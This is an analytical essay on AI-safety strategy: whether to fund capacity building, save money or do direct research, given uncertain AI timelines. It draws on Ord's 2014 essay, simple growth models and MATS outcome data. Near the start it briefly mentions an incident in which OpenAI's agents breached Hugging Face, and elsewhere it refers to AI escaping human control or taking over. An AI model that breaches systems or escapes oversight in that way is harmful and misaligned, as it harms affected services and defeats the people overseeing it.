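# When to build capacity and when to work directly on AI risk: models of timing

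## The choice between acting now, building capacity and saving

People who work on AI safety try to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. They have to decide how to spread limited money and working time over the years before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale) arrives, and nobody knows how many years that will be. A small literature of informal essays and economics-style mathematical models deals with this problem. In an early contribution, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord named five effects that make an hour of work worth more or less depending on its date, and thought it quite plausible that the date could change the value of that hour tenfold.

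### Three uses of money and labour

Direct work, such as safety research or drafting a rule, itself lowers the risk. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

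Capacity building means spending effort now to have more or better researchers, institutions, knowledge or influence later. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, is a well-known example. Its call for applications, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, lists twelve weeks of mentoring, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing and meals. Each fellow therefore costs at least $27,000 before staff pay, and most of the return comes after the programme ends.

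Saving means keeping money invested so that there is more to give away later. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss an ambitious version in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from Forethought, the research organisation where both work. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply. MacAskill and Davidson think that a donor who invests before it could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100, and they argue for spending most of it during the explosion. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the funding platform Manifund, puts the figure at 30–50%.

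Some donors save because they have no choice yet. In August 2026, Manifund pointed to the many donors who had promised to give but whose wealth was in shares of Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies that they could not yet sell. Those shares could lose much of their value before the donors can sell them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

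A single project often does direct work and builds capacity at the same time. MATS trains researchers, and its fellows have also co-written more than 150 papers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which Coefficient Giving asked 329 people, most of them in or near work on catastrophic risk, what had shaped their careers. Only nine put Redwood among their top four influences, but training people is not Redwood's main business. Direct work can also draw people in by showing that there is something useful to do.

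MacAskill, as Manifund quotes him, divides philanthropy into ordinary donations, investment, and spending now that makes later giving larger and more effective. Manifund replies that ordinary donations are mostly the third kind. A grant made today seeds an organisation that needs years to become established, and it gives the donor practice and something to evaluate. If Manifund is right, a model that assigns each dollar to only one use will undervalue many grants.

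The line between saving and capacity building is also partly a matter of convenience. Ord counted investing money and recruiting people as two forms of growth. But money can be held for later and spent on any problem, while a trained researcher has particular skills and produces work every year, whether or not that year is the best time for it.

### Stocks, flows and returns

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, and a flow is an amount per year. The number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI is a stock. It rose from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, according to *Building the Field of AI Safety*. The amount that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gives away each year is a flow, and it was over $150 million in 2025.

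Direct research adds to the stock of knowledge about making AI safe, capacity building adds people and institutions, and saving adds capital. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models safety research as accumulating knowledge that lowers later danger. The total research that trained people produce depends on how many years they have to work, so the arrival date matters much more to someone who trains researchers than to someone who finishes a piece of research this year.

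Two factors affect these quantities. The first is diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of work achieves less than the one before. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this for a problem whose difficulty nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand. The chance of solving such a problem rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the total work done on it, *x*, so the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/*x*. An extra researcher-year on top of 100 is therefore worth ten times as much as one on top of 1,000.

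The other force is compounding, or growth on top of earlier growth. A stock that grows at a yearly rate *r* for *t* years multiplies by (1 + *r*)^*t*. Ord estimated that ordinary investments, growing at a few percent a year after inflation, would let a donor buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. A group of people can grow faster, since recruits go on to recruit others. The effective altruism movement has supplied many of the field's people and much of its money. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the movement has grown by 10–25% a year, which over ten years would multiply its size by 2.6 to 9.3. Ord expected such growth to level off once the people who were easiest to reach had joined.

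### The arrival date as a probability distribution

Anyone who relies on compounding assumes there will be time for it. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence is too thin to pin down when AI will have transformative effects, and asks how to plan wisely if that is so. The usual first step is to replace the single date with a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible date. In this literature, "timelines" means such a distribution.

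There are two standard ways to describe it. The survival curve, *S*(*t*), gives the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year *t*. It starts at 100% and can only fall. The hazard rate, *h*(*t*), is the chance that AI arrives during year *t*, given that it has not arrived before:

*h*(*t*) = [*S*(*t* − 1) − *S*(*t*)] / *S*(*t* − 1)

Hazard rates can be converted back into a survival curve by multiplying together each year's chance of passing without transformative AI. With a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance of reaching year five without transformative AI is 0.9^5, or 59%, and the chance of reaching year ten is 35%. Economists also use "hazard" for the chance of the catastrophe itself, as Gan does. This is a different quantity, because AI can arrive without a catastrophe.

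Some models treat the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) as a deadline after which further effort is worth nothing. MacAskill and Davidson reject such a deadline, and much of their case for saving depends on this.

### Three questions about timing

People often argue about "timing" when they are in fact answering different questions.

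One question is what order to do different kinds of work in, such as whether recruitment should come before or after specialised technical research. Ord addressed this question.

People working on AI risk also have to choose which arrival dates to aim at. Cotton-Barratt separates this choice from the order of tasks, and compares safety work for a world where AI comes within two decades with work for a world where it comes in the five decades after that. Somebody preparing for early arrival might make assumptions about what the AI will be like and solve the problem for that case only, while somebody with more time could try for a more general solution. Forethought breaks the choice into the probability of each date and the leverage at that date, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives then. A date with a 10% chance deserves more attention than one with a 30% chance if its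 leverage is more than three times as high.

Funders must also decide how fast to spend their capital. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, MacAskill discusses the general choice between giving now and investing to give later. He notes that strong arguments for giving now might also be arguments for taking out a loan to give even more now, at least when interest rates are low. In favour of waiting, 80,000 Hours' interview with the economist Phil Trammell, *becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, stresses how much more later donors will know. A donor two hundred years ago could not have paid for bed nets against malaria, because nobody had invented them.

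Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team spends quickly, but on people who will do much of their work in the future. People with the same forecast can also have good reason to plan for different dates. Forethought finds that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. Researchers who can start immediately have the most leverage at the short end of that range, and funders at the long end, because it takes time to find good uses for large sums.

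### A worked example

The usual argument for capacity building is the multiplier effect. In Bergal's version, a person can spend a little time on direct work, or use that time to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. The friend's career is worth far more than the time spent persuading them. Bergal notes that the argument depends on how good the forgone work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people. It also depends on how long the friend's career can matter, and a small example with an uncertain arrival date shows how much.

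Suppose a senior researcher has one year to allocate, and transformative AI will arrive in 2, 4 or 10 years, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. If she does research, she produces 1 unit of it. If she mentors two newcomers instead, she produces none herself, but starting two years from now the pair together produce 1 unit a year until transformative AI arrives.

| Arrival | Chance | Chance AI has still not arrived just after this date | Hazard at this date | Units from research | Units from mentoring |
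|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | 60% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 years | 30% | 30% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10 years | 30% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 8 |

The chance of arrival at year four is 30%, but the hazard that year is 50%. Once arrival at year two has been ruled out, 60 percentage points of probability remain, and 30 of them fall on year four.

Mentoring yields an expected 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.0 units, against 1 for research. The survival curve gives the same answer. The newcomers produce 1 unit a year until AI arrives, so their expected output is the area under the curve from year two onward, which is two years at 60% plus six years at 30%, or 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0.

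The outcomes behind the average of 3.0 units vary widely. The most likely one is that the mentor gets nothing, and the ten-year case supplies 2.4 of the 3.0 units. Still, the ranking is not very sensitive to timing. If the four- and ten-year cases stay equally likely, research comes out ahead only when the chance of arrival in two years exceeds 80%. Mentoring also yields exactly 1 more unit in every case if newcomers start producing a year sooner. Such a speedup may be realistic, since one commenter on Bergal's essay says the gap between first engagement and useful work is under a year in many cases.

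In the same example, suppose a funder invests the price of the researcher's year at 5% a year and plans to buy research after three years at today's prices. The money will then buy 1.16 units, but the chance that AI has not yet arrived is only 60%, so the expected yield is 0.69 units. To match research done now, the investment would have to return about 19% a year. The result would be very different with the returns that MacAskill and Davidson have in mind, and they do not accept that AI's arrival is a deadline.

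The result of 3.0 against 1 depends on two assumptions. The first is that every unit of research counts equally whenever AI arrives. If returns diminish, a unit counts for more in the two-year world, where few people have had time to contribute, and a large enough difference would reverse the ranking. Late units might also count for less than early ones. A commenter on Bergal's essay guesses that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability.

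The second assumption is that the trained people stay in the field and work on the right problem. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. At that rate, the 3.0 units fall to 2.4. If half of the newcomers would have entered the field without a mentor, her mentoring adds only 1.2 units, barely more than her research would. MATS's figure also covers only four years of alumni, while the example assumes that people stay for ten.

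The senior researcher could also choose the wrong problem, and she may face a greater risk of this because she has to pick her topic today, while the newcomers can pick theirs in two years and change it later. If only half of today's promising topics turn out to matter, her 1 unit falls to 0.5 in expectation, while theirs may fall by less.

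## The argument that early effort should build capacity and set direction

Ord's 2014 essay begins with the danger that a researcher who picks her topic too early can waste years. Ord imagines somebody who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She could not have known this at the start, but she would have achieved more by doing her work later.

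Ord concluded that people trying to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) should spend the coming decade mostly building capacity and choosing a direction. Most research on specific risks could follow in later decades.

### Premises and conclusion

The argument has six premises:

1. Nearsightedness: the further off a threat is, the less people know about its form, its likelihood and the best ways to reduce it. Other things being equal, an hour of direct work is therefore worth more the later it comes.
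2. Course setting: if an effort is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction improves more of the work that follows.
3. Self-improvement: skills, political influence and well-run organisations help in every later year, as long as they last and need little upkeep.
4. Growth: invested money earns returns, and recruits bring in more recruits.
5. Serial depth: some research has to pass through many stages in order, so part of it has to start early.
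6. Distance: in 2014, most of the risk from AI was still 25 to 35 years away.

Early years therefore suit course setting, self-improvement and growth, while later years suit direct work. Career advice would also change over the decades, from helping to build the movement or find its direction, to gathering resources with many possible uses, and finally to doing specialist technical work. Ord allowed for some early research because of serial depth, but he was least sure of this effect. Examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

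Nearsightedness would also count against building capacity early if the capacity were narrow. Ord answers that money, political influence and committed supporters stay useful whichever threat turns out to matter most. This is a much better defence of building a general fund or a broad movement than of training ten people in one technique.

Ord suggested that specific research in 2014 might well have had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value, though he did not say compared with what, and that an early hour of movement building might bring in a hundred hours of later labour. He offered these figures as plausible sizes without deriving them from a model, and asked for quantitative work.

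### The forecasts behind the 25 to 35 years

Ord based the date on a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and 170 (31%) responded. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the median was 2050.

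The survey also asked for the year by which the chance would reach 10%. The median answer was 2022, or 2024 among the most-cited researchers. Both dates fell within ten years of Ord's essay, the decade he wanted to devote mainly to building capacity. A median of 2040 also puts half of the probability before 2040, so it doesn't guarantee that 25 years remain. Müller and Bostrom also warned that predictions about AI tend to land about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them.

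Ord later gave early dates more weight and, in a note added to the essay, credited Cotton-Barratt with "a major additional reason" for early direct work. If AI comes early, few people will have worked on the problem, so each extra hour of work is more valuable. One of the first replies to Ord, in July 2014, made a similar point.

Other people expected AI sooner. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant perhaps 10 or 20 years. People who held that view wanted safety research, international agreement on dangerous systems and better security at AI companies to start right away, because these could take years or decades. They could agree with Ord that preparation takes time, but they disagreed with him about how much of the available time it would use up.

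### How well early researchers could see ahead

The 2012–2013 survey provides some of the best evidence for nearsightedness. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, while artificial neural networks got 39.6% and large-scale datasets 35.5%. Today's leading models are neural networks trained on enormous datasets, so about six in ten responses left out the central technique. A safety researcher of that time who tailored her work to the approach experts favoured most would probably have prepared for the wrong kind of AI.

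The record of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI 2024), also fits Ord's premise. MIRI is one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. By December 2020, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, had written that the programme had "largely failed". *Have we already lost*, a post from 2026, extends this verdict to several other ambitious programmes, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers are still working on all of these other programmes, but none has succeeded on a large scale.

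Still, these failures do not confirm that early research was worth a tenth of later research. A programme can fail because the problem is hard, in which case a later attempt would fail too. Nearsightedness explains the failure only if people who know more about the eventual AI systems would do better. There were also few attempts. One commenter on MIRI's update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment.

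Some early work did prove relevant. In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), the AI professor David Krueger recalls doing early research on reward modelling, in which developers train one model to predict what people will approve of and use it to steer another. Developers later relied on this method to make large language models useful. Krueger adds that it did little to make AI trustworthy, and that he insisted that an early research agenda state this limitation. The early researchers therefore picked a relevant method and saw its main weakness, but did not solve the problem that worried them.

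Nearsightedness also weakens the case for early course setting, a point Ord does not discuss. Working out the best direction requires the same knowledge of a distant threat that direct work does. MIRI is an example of how valuable an early correction can be. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Changing course early meant that MIRI spent less time trying to speed up the danger it later wanted to prevent.

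But MIRI kept changing direction. It concentrated on building communities from about 2006 to 2012, on theoretical research from 2013, on the engineering programme from 2017, and on policy and public communication from 2023. None of these phases lasted more than about seven years, and a correction is less valuable when another soon replaces it. Yudkowsky also changed his mind while looking into alignment for the first time, so work on the problem itself set the new direction.

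### Whether early capacity lasts

A movement would need many years to grow as much as Ord had in mind. He thought a movement could grow by a double-digit percentage a year for a time. At 10% a year, a tenfold increase takes 24 years and a hundredfold increase takes 48. Even at 25% a year, these increases take 10 and 21 years. A good recruiter may bring in people faster than the movement as a whole grows. But Ord warned that growing too fast could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse.

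People close to the movement put a high value on recruits. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, respondents estimated that filling a junior position was worth an average of $272,222 to an organisation, and that gaining one more person of that calibre was worth $2,037,500 to the community, about seven times as much. For senior people the ratio was about five. These estimates are opinions, and they compare a whole career with a single hire, so they only loosely support Ord's factor of ten.

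A commenter who answered Ord in July 2014 pointed out that the movement might disband or its members lose interest, which is a reason to use people's efforts while they are available. If a movement has a 5% chance of falling apart each year, it has a 21% chance of lasting 30 years, and a tenfold gain that arrives only at the end shrinks to about twofold in expectation. Published research can stay useful after its authors have left. Ord would reply that work to prevent a collapse is itself a form of early self-improvement. This is persuasive if a little management can remove most of the danger, but less so if movements dissolve for reasons their members can't control.

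### Research as a way to build the field

Ord made exceptions for some early research. It could show whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. It could gain the subject enough academic respect to attract mainstream researchers, who would then do far more work than the early group could. It could also help with fundraising and recruitment, since a movement that stays abstract for too long is hard to maintain. Ord did not think these cases changed his overall conclusion, because the early research in each is valuable for improving direction or growth.

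The 2014 commenter went further, arguing that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do research, while people who only talk about it attract talkers. The commenter also argued that a group learns things from concrete work that it cannot learn from planning, much as a software team learns by building something and adjusting it. A group should therefore start on something that looks important and see who joins and where it leads, rather than spend ten years working out the best approach in theory.

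If the commenter is right, the exceptions may cover much of early research. Ord's argument is then of little use for deciding how to divide hours between research and recruitment, since the same hour can serve both. It is more useful for choosing projects. An early researcher should choose a study that could change other people's plans, or that newcomers can build on, over one that solves a narrow problem for a system that doesn't exist yet.

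The hope for academic respect came true only in part. According to Krueger, AI safety gained some acceptance, perhaps grudging, as a research topic, and practical work on it grew slowly for a few years, then surged from 2020, when developers needed alignment methods to get useful behaviour out of large language models. Krueger does not think curiosity or worries about extinction drew most of these researchers in. The mainstream attention that Ord wanted therefore owed much to commercial demand and might have arrived without the early papers. The early group also kept its distance from universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem.

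The commenter's last point was that an outstanding AI researcher should probably do AI research, and an outstanding advocate should build the movement. Ord's factors describe an average hour of work, so even if growth work is worth ten times as much as research for an average person, someone twenty times better at research than at recruiting should still do research.

### The essay's return in January 2026

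In January 2026 Toby Tremlett featured the twelve-year-old essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He asked whether the movement had used its resources well since 2014, or should have built up more funding, power, general expertise and community. Readers could also vote in a poll on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research.

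Three people explained their answers under Ord's essay. One leaned towards growth because they thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems, and had repeatedly taken people and money away from projects that were growing well. They hesitated to be very confident, since this meant criticising what had been "a pretty marked success". Another thought it might have been worth investing in growth in the style of the School for Moral Ambition, which had got Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. The third based her answer largely on her view that people who expect AI soon had more influence on the debate than their case deserved.

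None of the three tried to estimate the value of the forgone research. The poll also concerned effective altruism as a whole, which works on global health and animal welfare as well as AI. The movement's members could have spent too little on growth overall and also too little on AI safety research.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, faced Ord's choice himself in 2015 or 2016, when he and his colleagues concluded that it was a good time to work on AI. He kept building the effective altruism movement instead, because he thought it suited his skills better, he was unsure about AI, and a general movement could switch to another problem later. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he almost wished he had followed the advice to work on AI. Many of the people who followed it now hold senior positions in nonprofits, safety teams and government.

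These people did direct work early and gained skills and influence from it, so their careers support the 2014 commenter as much as Ord. But they are the ones whose choice turned out well, and people who left the field or worked on a dead end are harder to find. Todd has since moved to working directly on AI, because shorter timelines strengthen the case for it. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced a similar change for the organisation, with less broad community building and little or no research into careers outside AI.

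### The same argument with 3, 10 and 30 years left

Ord's essay recommended emphasizing capacity for a decade, and that decade ended in 2024. Even someone who still expects human-level AI in 2040 now has about 14 years left, down from 26 in 2014.

His magnitudes can be roughly extended to other arrival dates. Suppose an hour of research just before transformative AI arrives is worth 1. Thirty years earlier, nearsightedness reduces the value of an hour of research to 0.1, while an hour of growth work is worth 10. If both effects compound at a steady rate, each amounts to about 8% a year. With *T* years left, an hour of research now is worth 10^(−*T*/30) and an hour of growth work now is worth 10^(*T*/30).

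| Years left | Value of an hour of research now | Value of an hour of growth work now | Growth work divided by research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.15 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 |

The ratios in the last column apply if Ord meant ten times the value of later research. If he meant ten times the value of research done now, they fall to 1.3, 2.2 and 10.

With 30 years left, capacity building beats direct work by a wide margin. A 5% yearly risk of collapse would cut the ratio from 100 to 21, and even the lower reading of Ord's figure would leave a ratio of about 2. The argument for building capacity early was therefore fairly robust for anyone confident of having 30 years.

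With ten years left, the type of capacity matters more. The same risk of collapse reduces the ratio from 4.6 to 2.8, and a programme that takes eight years to produce useful people leaves them only two years to work. Todd suggests that someone who spends ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, but most of that advantage would come too late if AI arrived in year nine.

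Todd advises aiming for a date somewhat later than the earliest plausible one, where a person's rising ability crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. The best date need not be at that crossing, however. Preparation stops being worthwhile once another year of it would raise a person's ability by a smaller percentage than the delay would lower the value of their help. Students usually reach that point later than established professionals, who have less to gain from preparation.

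With 3 years left, growth work loses almost all of its advantage if recruits need one year of training. They then have two years to contribute instead of three, so the value of growth work falls from 1.26 to 0.84, barely above the 0.79 for research. If training takes 18 months, research is worth more.

Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection to direct work when AI is close. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which defines AGI as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, notes that most of the relevant companies, people and technologies are already in place, which makes planning easier. It advises anyone who plans to do one thing in order to do another later to consider trying the second thing now. In November 2026, its author's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was around the end of 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

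Even so, the post recommends some capacity building, such as making safety experts known to political leaders before a government takes control of AI projects. An official who already trusts an expert can call her the same day, whereas a student may need years to become useful. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger argument against slow capacity building than against capacity building in general.

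If AGI is close, slow research may not finish in time to help. MIRI turned to policy and communication because it doubted that alignment research could succeed in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the risk more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median estimate was nine years until AGI. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed with the change. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade regulators than public messages.

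People who cannot tell which of these cases is real have a further reason to favour general capacity. *How I’m thinking about the next 3 years*, a post by an advocate for reducing the suffering of people and animals, treats 3 to 15 years as a plausible range and recommends building influence and good judgement that would help in many possible futures. But it adds that people eventually have to stop building capacity and bet it on particular projects.

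## How a research field grows

Ord's argument for recruiting early relies on compounding, since recruits go on to recruit and train others. An early recruit is worth far more if this can continue for decades than if the field soon runs out of people who want to join or people who can train them.

### Exponential and logistic growth

In the simplest model, a field grows at the same percentage rate whatever its size. If *N* is the number of people in the field, *g* the growth rate and *t* the time in years, then

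d*N*/d*t* = *gN*, so *N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × e^(*gt*)

Under exponential growth, a field that starts with 10% more people has 10% more people at every later date, so the effect of an extra recruit at the start grows in proportion to the field.

Logistic growth adds a ceiling, *M*, the largest size the field can reach:

d*N*/d*t* = *gN*(1 − *N*/*M*)

The bracket is close to 1 while the field is small, so growth looks exponential at first. The bracket falls to one half when the field reaches half its maximum size, and to zero when the field reaches the maximum.

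Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, worked out what a recruit is worth when growth levels off. His example is a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 people a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead of schedule, which adds 90,000 person-days of work over the whole period, or about 25 years of work per extra recruit. Each would add only about 2.5 years if the movement stopped growing at 20,000 people, and about 2,500 years if it reached 10 million. He warned that this method probably overstates the value, because a recruitment drive does not bring forward everything else that helps a movement grow, such as general awareness of it.

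The same method works when the work must be done before transformative AI arrives. Suppose AI safety has 1,000 people and is currently adding 200 a year. One extra recruit puts the field 1/200 of a year ahead, so the extra work done before the deadline is roughly the number of people the field adds by then, divided by 200. The table gives this extra work in person-years, including the recruit's own.

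| Largest possible size of the field | AI arrives in 5 years | AI arrives in 10 years | AI arrives in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (exponential) | 8.6 | 32 | 268 |
| 10,000 people | 7.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 2,000 people | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

If AI is five years away, a recruit adds about as many person-years of work to a field limited to 10,000 researchers as to one with no limit, but if AI is twenty years away, she adds nearly seven times as many without the limit. With a limit of 2,000, a recruit who works for all twenty years adds only 5 person-years, because she takes a place that somebody else would soon have filled.

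Recruits also become less valuable as the field fills up. With a ceiling of 10,000 people and no deadline, an extra recruit is worth 45 person-years when the field has 1,000 people, 9 when it has 5,000, and 5 when it has 9,000.

### Sempere and Trammell's model

The logistic curve assumes a ceiling without explaining it, and it leaves out money. Nuño Sempere's *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021) covers both. Sempere was mentored by the economist Phil Trammell while developing the model, and they had the effective altruism movement in mind.

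The movement has labour, *L*, and capital. At each moment it divides its people between direct work, recruitment and earning money to donate ("earning to give"). It divides its money between direct work, recruitment and investment. Labour changes as follows:

d*L*/d*t* = −*dL* + *f*(labour spent on recruitment, money spent on recruitment)

Here *d* is the share of members who leave or die each year, and *f* gives the number of new recruits. Invested money earns a return *r*, and labour productivity grows at a rate *γ*. The movement tries to maximise the total value of its direct work over time, with later value discounted at a rate *δ*. If *D* is the amount of direct work at a given moment, its value is

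*U*(*D*) = *D*^(1−*η*) / (1 − *η*)

The parameter *η* sets how fast returns diminish. At *η* = 0 every unit of direct work counts equally, and at *η* = 1 the formula becomes a logarithm.

A movement divides its time best when an extra hour of recruitment is worth as much as an extra hour of direct work. Recruitment has the advantage while people are easy to find, because one recruit can supply many years of work. The advantage shrinks as recruits become scarcer and as a larger movement loses more members each year. If 5% of members leave annually and the movement can attract at most 1,000 new people a year, it will stop growing at 20,000 members. Halving the share who leave would raise that limit to 40,000.

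The switch to direct work is never complete, because a stable movement still has to replace the people it loses. In the long run, total labour and the shares going to recruitment and direct work settle at constant values. If 5% of members leave each year and each recruiter brings in one person every two years, a tenth of the members have to recruit to keep the numbers level.

Spending on recruitment and spending on direct work both keep growing, but at different rates, so nearly the whole budget eventually goes to whichever one lets money make up for scarce labour more effectively. Earning to give fades out in the long run, since a movement with growing capital and a fixed number of people needs their labour more than their donations. In a podcast interview in March 2020, Trammell had argued that earning to give would keep its value because the ratio of capital to labour would only fluctuate.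 He and Sempere concluded from the model that this argument was wrong.

The ceiling on labour depends on the choice of *f*. Sempere and Trammell assume that recruitment has steep diminishing returns that no amount of money can overcome. In the discussion under *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, Sempere notes that a movement with growing capital can grow forever if the number of recruits instead rises with the square root of recruiters' labour times money. An early version of the model had gentler diminishing returns, and with plausible values the movement grew by about 3% a year indefinitely, with about a fifth of its labour and most of its spending going to recruitment. Sempere suggests looking at data and historical movements to see which assumption is realistic.

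These long-run results also require a "patient" movement, which means that

*δ* < *r* − *γη*

When this holds, the movement's spending should grow faster than labour productivity. With a 6% return, 3% productivity growth and *η* = 1.1, the discount rate *δ* has to be below 2.7%. Many people who work on AI safety would exceed this limit. If they think their work will be useless once transformative AI arrives, they should include its yearly hazard rate in *δ*, and a hazard of 10% is far above the limit. One commenter pointed out that donors leave and nonprofits change their values too, so movements lose capital as well as people. In the model, losing capital has the same effect as a lower return on investment. If 3% of the money drifts away each year, the condition fails even with a discount rate of zero.

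Another gap for AI risk in particular is that the model treats *δ* as fixed, although a movement that reduces existential risk is trying to lower part of it. The model also leaves out research that makes later work more productive. It is therefore more useful for understanding why recruitment gives way to direct work than for choosing how much to spend on AI safety this year.

### The size of the field

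In 2025, about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations devoted at least partly to AI safety. About 600 did technical research at nearly 70 organisations, and about 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy at 45. Estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. Since 2010, the number of technical staff has followed an exponential trend of 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years, and the number of technical organisations has grown by 24% a year. Growth in non-technical staff has been roughly linear, although it sped up around 2023.

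These counts rely on organisations' websites and on guesses about how many staff work on safety. The count includes 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there estimated 18. It also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though someone who works there thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The count misses people who do safety research at organisations that aren't labelled as safety organisations.

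With errors this large, we can't tell which growth curve the field is on. In the example above, a field with a ceiling of 10,000 is only 7% smaller after five years than a field with no ceiling. Asya Bergal's experience as a grantmaker is weak evidence of levelling off. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* she recalls that around 2021 she thought capacity-building grants were several times as valuable as technical research grants, perhaps ten times. She still considers capacity building underrated, but says the opportunities in technical research now look much better. That improvement could also come from having better AI systems to study.

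Published research has grown faster than headcount. The leading machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, and safety's share of accepted papers rose to 8.3%, from 0.3% in 2019. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so some borderline papers may be misclassified, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold increase.

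### Where trainees end up

MATS has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021. When it advertised its ninth programme, it said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working in the field. That looks high for a career change, but it excludes more recent graduates, so those still looking for work did not lower it. In an earlier MATS survey of alumni, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or on control (keeping an AI system safe even if its goals are bad), and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. Independent research can be valuable, but it often depends on a short grant.

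A third survey, from 2025, received responses from 123 alumni, roughly a quarter of those trained by then. Depending on the cohort, 50–80% or more of respondents worked at a safety nonprofit or company. An analysis for MATS treats the survey results as an upper limit on the programme's effect, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

Alumni in the same survey most often said they had gained better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Skills make a researcher more productive wherever she works, but a stronger CV or a reference may only help her win a job that another capable applicant would have taken. In that case, the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute in the job.

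Adding up different programmes' results can also overstate how many people entered the field, because several programmes may each take full credit for the same person. Of 647 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships, including MATS, 139 had taken part in at least one other fellowship.

### The price of a research year

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and field-building, commissioned models to compare programmes by cost. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year of work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness (making AI systems hold up against inputs designed to fool them). Students' work usually counts for less, and work on more relevant topics counts for more. A programme's benefit is how many more of these years are expected with it than without it.

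| Programme | Cost | Extra research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
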